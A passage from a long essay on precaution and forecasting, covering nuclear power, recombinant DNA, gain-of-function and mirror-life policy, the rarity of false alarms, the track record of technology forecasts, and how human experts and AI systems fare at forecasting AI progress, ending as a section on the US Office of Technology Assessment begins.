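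Lead still fits into Parson's table, because he classes harm from doses once thought safe as newly discovered. But this makes the table less useful as a guide, since nobody in 1926 could have been sure which row lead belonged in, though they could see who was paying for the research. The European Environment Agency found that misplaced certainty about safety helped delay action in most of the case studies in its first *Late lessons* volume. For lead, that certainty came mainly from one laboratory, and few rivals could check its work.

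### Nuclear power

Nobody can calculate the chance of a severe reactor accident with much confidence. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* mentions an official American study from 1975 that put the chance of an accident like the 1979 one at Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. A country with 70 reactors could expect such an accident about every four years at the higher estimate and about every 360 years at the lower.

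Parson counts nuclear power as well managed because people compensated for weak knowledge with strong control. Engineers added several layers of protection, so that one failure was unlikely to become a disaster. There were few plants, run by competent organisations that learned from minor faults. People dreaded a meltdown, so hardly anybody opposed strict safety rules in principle. Parson accepts that some precautions may have cost more than they were worth.

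At Three Mile Island, the public received so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Parson also puts public radiation deaths from the 2011 Fukushima accident at about zero, and attributes roughly fifty deaths to the evacuation. Japanese authorities have since linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships of evacuation and displacement, so the evacuation, a precaution, may have killed more people there than radiation did.

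The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 soon killed about 35 people, and Parson uses a UN projection of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. One estimate put deaths from American coal-fired power stations at 13,200 in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004. Parson imagines replacing every American coal plant with Soviet reactors, run by Soviet operators with Soviet emergency procedures, and finds that even three accidents like Chernobyl a year would kill fewer people than coal.

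The comparison depends on the death toll used for Chernobyl. In 2006 the World Health Organization projected up to 9,000 cancer deaths in the three worst-affected countries. On that figure, one such accident a year in the United States would kill fewer people than coal, but two would kill more. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated 16,000 deaths for Europe as a whole, with a wide margin of error, which would make even one a year slightly deadlier than coal. The comparison also leaves out other harms, such as hundreds of thousands of people having to leave their homes. But Chernobyl happened only once, so Parson is still right that coal killed far more people in normal operation than nuclear power did in its worst accident.

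The risk analyst John Graham argued in 2004 that fear of nuclear power led the United States to burn more coal. Hansen and Tickner reply that the nuclear slowdown began before Three Mile Island and was mainly economic. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecasters had expected. These economic pressures explain the slowdown in the 1970s better than they explain why so few orders followed in later decades.

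Parson does not treat a low death toll as proof of safety, because a few decades may be too short to judge a system that fails rarely but badly. He also considers long-lived waste and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons unresolved risks.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on adding genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that lacked them, and on joining bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses.

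Researchers appear to have kept to this voluntary moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the moratorium. They agreed to match the safeguards to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead with ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted the most dangerous experiments to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976.

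NIH researchers then tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They found that the virus was much less infectious in that form than on its own. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978. Patients could buy human insulin from modified bacteria by 1982, so the precautions had not delayed medicine for very long.

Parson thinks conditions were good for control because governments funded most of the research and could set requirements for it, and because the scientists were a small community who knew each other. But he admits that the scientists may have managed the risk well, or may have gone through a reassuring ritual and been lucky.

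The absence of a disaster does little to show whether the safeguards mattered. If the experiments had a 1% chance of causing a disaster without safeguards and a 0.1% chance with them, nothing would have gone wrong 99% of the time without safeguards and 99.9% of the time with them. The mouse experiments are better evidence, and they suggest a third possibility, that there was never much danger. Even if that is right, the moratorium was a reasonable precaution in 1974, because it did little harm and scientists could lift it once they knew more.

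The guidelines lasted half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk research.

### Gain-of-function research

The same methods have worked less well for gain-of-function research, which makes a germ more dangerous in order to study it. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work in January 2012 for a planned 60 days, and resumed it a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, a briefing for the US Congress, traces later American policy to this pause. The government stopped funding some of the experiments in 2014, resumed funding them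 under a review system in 2017, and wrote new rules in 2024.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, makes the ban permanent. It covers seven outcomes, including making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. An independent board will review projects that might produce one of these outcomes, and agencies have 180 days to write detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the board are in place.

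The policy depends heavily on foresight. It applies to research that has a "substantial risk" of producing a listed outcome and could seriously harm society. Scientists must state in writing, before applying for funding, whether their work falls under it. Experiments are worth doing partly because they can produce surprises, but scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous research they had not anticipated can lose federal funds for up to five years.

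Some scientists who wanted tighter rules on high-risk pathogen research dislike the new US policy. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on a Chinese news site, reports that the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove both too loose and too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University fears that it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Agencies had suspended 40 projects since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a related worry that limiting this research will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

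Biologists in 1975 could use mice to test whether their fears were justified, but there is no comparably safe way to find out whether an altered flu virus would cause a human pandemic. Even a pandemic may not answer the question, because its origin can remain disputed. People still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident or an infected animal.

The policy also does not stop researchers from designing dangerous organisms on a computer, unless they work with a country or institution listed as a security concern. A White House group will monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

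### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to build nearly all its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Because immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, they might fail to detect it. Viruses and other organisms that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

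The scientists who warned against creating mirror life backed their warning with a 299-page technical report, and several of them had once hoped to create mirror organisms themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The scientists estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

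Scientists used established immunology and ecology to identify the possible danger of mirror bacteria before anyone had a product to defend, whereas CFC makers learned of the danger after decades of sales. The scientists also had little to give up, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as drugs that last longer in the body, without making anything alive. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that those who gave the warning do not think anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

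Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study, argue that regulating the technology in stages as people learn more about it would offer little protection, because there may be few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. They recommend that the United States promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and work openly with China. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues more generally for early precaution against rare catastrophes. His argument rests more on people's inability to learn from experience in such cases than on uncertainty as such. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable also supports restraint, since it would be extremely hard to undo the creation of a self-replicating organism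 that nobody can recall.

Deciding which experiments should stop is harder. In 2022 researchers in Hangzhou made a mirror version of an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Such an enzyme can help make durable drugs, but it would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria. These measures could prepare the way for government action. The article in The Straits Times also favours checking orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

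The American policy of July 2026 classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. The funding ban appears in a footnote and does not cover private money. 虎嗅网 reports that, as of September 2026, no government had passed a law against making mirror life and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it. Ireland (2026) observes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving harder than people might think.

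If nobody makes mirror bacteria, nobody will find out whether they would have spread. Scientists can test parts of the argument, for instance by measuring how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, but they cannot safely test the conclusion. It would therefore be hard to tell successful prevention from a false alarm.

### How often warnings are right

Critics of precaution say that regulators who act on weak evidence will often restrict harmless things. The European Environment Agency asked industry for examples of this for its 2001 volume *Late lessons*, but Hansen and Tickner report that the editors received none they thought suitable. R. L. Maynard, reviewing the volume for a medical journal, called this "a very odd statement". If a company abandons a drug after a worrying laboratory test, nobody will learn whether it would have hurt patients. Maynard noted that the contributors clearly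 felt regulators often got things wrong, but objected that there was no way of knowing how often they got things right.

In its 2013 volume, the agency tried to fill the gap. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if a regulator had acted and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the suspected danger did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and scientists had not settled another third. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or cases where reducing one risk would have increased another.

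Only four cases met the definition. American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned, which it did not. They required a health warning on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and they were slow to allow the irradiation of food. The fourth case was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, but the vaccination programme led to some deaths.

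One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which would have been easier to reverse than vaccinating everyone at once. Officials feared that people would die while the doses were on their way, a sensible worry because most of the vaccine in 1957 had arrived too late. The experts who raised the false alarm knew the history of influenza well.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precaution. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox had already challenged an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He objected that it classed highly uncertain risks as real, relying in some cases on statistical associations that might not have been causal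 and in others on assumptions that regulators had deliberately made pessimistic. It therefore required less evidence to class a danger as real than to class it as a false alarm.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on how the unresolved cases are counted. If about 29 of the 88 cases were real, four were false and the rest are set aside, false alarms make up about 12%. If the 29 or so unresolved cases all turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on each of them, the share would be just over half. Officials can't use either figure to judge how far to trust the next warning, because Hansen and Tickner took most of their cases from a few books and articles by people looking for overreaction. The 2001 volume is biased the other way, towards warnings that people had ignored.

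A less biased study would choose its cases without regard to how they ended. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) describes one in which Jonathan Wiener and colleagues compared how Europe and the United States had regulated 100 risks, drawn at random from a list of nearly 3,000. They found that neither side was consistently more cautious. But they measured how strict the rules were, not whether the warnings behind them were right. To measure that, researchers would have to follow a random sample of warnings for decades, including those that officials ignored. Even then, they couldn't tell whether a warning had been right if people acted on it and no harm followed.

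## How accurate forecasts of technology have been

A forecast that engineers will build something by a certain date is easier to check than a warning of harm. Since the 1970s, several researchers have counted how many old predictions came true. Most found that fewer than half did, though the figure depends heavily on which forecasts they counted and what they accepted as a success.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the subject made no difference. People who expected things to stay the same did about as well as people who expected change. Predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technological change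 itself, which is discouraging for technology assessment because assessors mostly want to know about effects.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently rate these forecasts on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". A forecast passed if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

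About 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts from 1967 passed. They were right about the widespread use of computers in business and satellites that broadcast directly to homes, but wrong about human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of their forecasts in computing and communications passed, compared with no more than half in any other field. Albright attributes this to the rise in computing power and the fall in its cost, which were both under way in 1967 and continued. This is plausible, but lasting trends are easier to identify in hindsight. Airliners had also been getting faster for decades by 1967, but apart from Concorde, they got no faster after that.

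A score of 45% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 to find out which innovations seemed obvious. But Kahn and Wiener gave some indication of their own confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably gave everything on the main list more than an 83% chance.

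The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how much such confidence costs a forecaster:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and someone who gives 90% to an event that does not happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. If Kahn and Wiener gave 90% to each of their 100 innovations and 45 came true, their average was:

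(45 × 0.01 + 55 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.45

A person who knew nothing about technology could have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser acknowledges that Kahn and Wiener may have meant something weaker by "very likely", perhaps as little as 65%. Their score would then have been about 0.29, still worse than 0.25.

### Better results for military technology

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable result. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare, nearly all for 2020, from five sets of works published since 1991. One of the works was a thriller by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then scored the forecasts from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true").

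The forecasts' average accuracy score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. Statements about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti conclude that people can forecast technology 20 or 30 years ahead well enough to guide research spending.

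Their test was fairly generous. A technology counted as available if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a complete system, was selling one or was using one experimentally, even if no army relied on it. They scored the forecasts in 2018, two years early. Both held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, which has a stake in whether long-range forecasts are useful.

Some forecasts on the list also contradicted each other. One source predicted that no ground or air platform would carry laser weapons, while two others predicted an aircraft with a laser that could destroy other aircraft. The sources disagreed about electromagnetic guns in the same way. A high average accuracy for the whole collection would not have helped a general who read all five sources in 2000 to choose between the conflicting forecasts.

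Usefulness may also be a better test of a forecast than accuracy. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast succeeds if people make better decisions with it than without it. By that standard, Kott and Perconti have a reasonable case, because research funders mainly need to know which lines of work are promising, and they judged that at least 72 of the 81 statements pointed to one. Someone assessing how armed drones will change the conduct of war needs a different kind of forecast, which Kott and Perconti deliberately excluded.

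### Getting the date right

Forecasters can correctly predict an invention but be wrong by decades about when it will arrive. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) examined nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

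A forecast counted as a success in that study if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time horizon. If someone in 1990 predicted an invention for 2000, it had to appear between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

One member of the team later got a different result with the same rule. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, assessed forecasts from 16 reports with horizons of at least ten years and found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The rule allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a 30-year forecast, so the similar rates do not show that people foresee events 30 years ahead as accurately as those ten years ahead.

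For technology alone, Mullins found a success rate of 37%, compared with 14% for long-range forecasts in the earlier study. Both studies used the same rule, so the choice of reports probably explains much of the difference. That choice may also exaggerate the advantage of some methods. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study.

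Forecasts about the economy were the least accurate, at 18%. This fits Wise's finding that the effects of machines are harder to predict than the machines themselves. But more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, so Mullins could not tell whether the subject or the method caused the low accuracy.

### How vague forecasts disappear

All these success rates leave out forecasts that nobody could check. In RAND's 1964 *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, experts predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, asks how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million in 2000 can be checked against the actual figure of about 370.

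Researchers who check the accuracy of old forecasts have to leave many out, at several stages. Kott and Perconti first dropped whole publications, including one they considered prescient, because the author had given no date. They then dropped vague statements, such as "growing role of information", from the rest. Mullins's team extracted only forecasts with a clear date, an identifiable method and reasonably specific wording, which gave them 769. They rejected eight of these as too vague, and could not establish what had happened in 326 of the remaining 761 because they lacked time or good records.

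Of the 435 forecasts that could be checked, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate across all extracted forecasts would be 20% if every unchecked forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide, and it excludes forecasts that were too vague to extract.

The forecasts precise enough to score probably tend to be about what machines can do, because it is easier to state precisely that a satellite will send a billion bits of data a second than that computers will change family life. Researchers also rarely count the technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their own study, since a country can be hurt as badly by a weapon it failed to anticipate as by one it wrongly expected.

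### What people expected of the telephone

American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) retells the usual story that William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents in 1876 and called the invention an "electrical toy". Western Union carried nearly 20 million telegrams that year, so Orton had some reason to be content with the telegraph.

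Many people who took the telephone seriously expected it to broadcast to audiences, as radio later did. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that broadcast news, share prices and reports from parliament, with plays and concerts in the evening. It gained more than 6,000 subscribers. Bell forecast the telephone's use much more accurately. In an 1878 letter to investors, he described wires that would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office and eventually connect cities.

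The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led a study of forecasts about the telephone to mark its centenary in 1976. Journalists and reformers, for example, had expected the telephone to defeat crime, but its developers and experts on policing had not. The researchers were more troubled by how few significant forecasts of social effects they found, and by how little historians and social scientists had written about those effects even afterwards.

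Pool remarked that explaining the past is almost as hard as predicting the future. People can make a good case that the telephone helped families move to the suburbs, and also that it helped companies gather their staff in skyscrapers. Scoring a forecast of a social effect requires knowing what the effect was, and after a hundred years of telephones, scholars still had only a rough idea.

### Forecasts of AI

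Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems. The organisers write precise questions and ask for probabilities, so nobody has to guess later what a forecaster meant. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The 169 participants included experts in these fields and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

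The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems in mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
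| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gives a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. There were only four questions, and progress on one test tends to go with progress on the others, so the errors were not fully independent. Still, the participants were predicting exam results about three years ahead rather than social change over decades.

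Participants were too optimistic about green technology, however. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. Because participants erred in both directions, a planner could not have corrected their technology forecasts just by making them all more optimistic.

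Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat extending the trend.

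The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future to trust. The people who forecast 2025 well disagreed about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Had they agreed, that would have been a reason to take their figure seriously. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A government therefore can't use the results so far to decide between an expert who fears that AI will cause human extinction and a superforecaster who doubts it. The questions that resolve in 2030 may help.

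### Capabilities, revenue and public opinion

People who followed AI closely made much better forecasts of test results over a single year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience working with or studying AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

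| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
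| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests and badly wrong only on cybersecurity. Revenue was nearly double what respondents expected, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The companies' revenue was actually running at about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. But even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is still less than actual revenue.

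Forecasters who followed AI closely underestimated customer demand for it and overestimated public concern, although they were right that concern would rise. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. If so, better statistics on how people use AI would improve the forecasts.

The evidence that people forecast capabilities better than effects is therefore decent but not overwhelming. Wise found this gap in a historical sample, and it also appeared in a couple of questions in the AI Digest survey. But in the 2022 tournament, some of the forecasters' worst mistakes were about capabilities. Forecasters seem to do best when a quantity has been changing steadily and someone has been measuring it, which is more often true of a machine's performance than of its effect on society. Even revenue is only a rough sign of use,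 and it doesn't show whether customers or anyone else ended up better off.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to track how forecasts change as AI develops. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in a programming test by the end of 2026 and 33% by 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of fifteen, so luck may have played a part, but the median forecast had put that score five years away.

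In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both changes are small, but the superforecasters' was larger and brought their average closer to the experts'.

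AI nearly reached one of the eighth wave's forecasts while the survey was still open. The question was how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

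One of the panel's questions is about the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. An unreleased OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. A panellist who had given AI a 10% chance of solving one by the end of 2026 would score 0.81 on that forecast, and one who had given it a 60% chance would score 0.16. The solution shows what AI can do but does not settle whether AI will leave mathematics in a better state. The Fields medallists and their critics have disputed that question since, and there is no agreed way to score forecasts about it.

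Even some questions about capability depend on opinion. In the eighth wave, experts gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. The question defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. But it resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists, so the forecasters are partly predicting their own future votes.

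### AI systems as forecasters

Some AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve soon. The main comparison of the two is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks it issues 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so no system can have read the answers. Half come from data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average over the next month or so. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether the United States will report 10,000 human cases of bird flu before a given date.

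*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected AI to catch up in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models. The trend line had again forecast well, as the announcement came within the range and four months before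 the expected date.

The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the newest systems have answered different ones. The institute has to link the two statistically through models that came in between, and it warns that this becomes less reliable with time. It has promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest, makes some sensible objections. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom revised their answers, whereas they normally discuss a question and keep updating. Earlier experiments found that teams beat individuals. Early results can also mislead. According to the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary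 rankings in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

ForecastBench also gives many systems the current market price, which they can simply copy. The price is already a good forecast because people who bet have a reason to be right. Bastani and colleagues found that one leading model, GPT-4.5, had mostly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994 between its answers and the prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August with the prices they were shown. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none reliably did better than the price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. On these questions, a government might have done about as well by looking up the price as by using any of these forecasters.

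Results from Metaculus, a forecasting website, also suggest that people and machines are close. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that two people came first and second in the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, and a system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer round, the same system was in about fortieth place. The cup has about fifty questions, which is too few to separate skill from luck at this level. Professional forecasters still led standard models from the big AI companies on Metaculus by a clear margin, though systems built for forecasting do better than those models.

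The clearest advantage of AI forecasters is their low cost. Alexander asked one how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and got an answer of 7% in five minutes for $8. Human superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars. An assessment office could ask such a system hundreds of questions about a new technology every week and see which answers were changing. That would help it notice problems sooner, provided it thought of the right questions.

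### From months to decades

None of these results tests whether AI can forecast the social effects of a technology over decades. Developers can improve a system on questions that resolve within months because they soon learn where it went wrong, but they would have to wait until the 2050s to check forecasts of the 2050s. They can try it on old questions, but recent training text may already contain the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, finds that tests said to show parity with superforecasters had not yet ruled out such leakage or statistical noise. Researchers could run a better test by training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it about 2020, though they would have to exclude every later document.

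Questions about the next thirty years also differ in kind from questions about the next two months. Most things change little in two months, which is why such simple rules did well in the 2022 tournament. Over thirty years, small changes build on one another and people make discoveries that, as Popper argued, nobody can describe in advance. A forecaster can be excellent at judging how fast unrest or interest rates will change without having any special insight into what people will invent.

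There is some evidence, though not much, about how well people forecast over long periods. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the tournaments that first identified superforecasters resolved within six months. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to run those tournaments, had earlier collected forecasts for up to 25 years ahead. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help people forecast some slow-moving events decades ahead. Both questions had answers that anyone could look up, which is rarely true of questions about a technology's social effects.

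Alexander's question about colds has this difficulty too. A second AI system's forecast was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was between 5% and 10%. The agreement is reassuring only if the forecasts were independent, and they may all have relied on the same facts and assumptions. According to the first system's explanation, nobody routinely counts colds in the United States, so even in 2040 it may be impossible to tell which forecaster was right.

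Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with checks on data centre activity. The two systems put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies have put much money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably not one that AI forecasters are good at. He admitted that this looked bad, since he had just predicted that other people would be too stubborn to trust them. He may well be right about what AI forecasters are good at, but nobody yet has the scores needed to check.

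## What technology assessment offices and responsible innovation programmes achieved

Legislators usually ask their advisers what a technology might do, who would gain or lose from it, and how they could respond. They seldom ask for a probability. The US Congress set up its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to answer such questions. Later, responsible innovation programmes tried to influence researchers while they were still designing a technology. The OTA and these programmes produced many reports and changed some people's minds, but there is much less evidence that they changed the technologies.

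### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

In the 1960s many members of Congress felt outmatched by the President's scientific advisers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the very scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend its money. OTA gave Congress advisers of its own. A full assessment went roughly like this:

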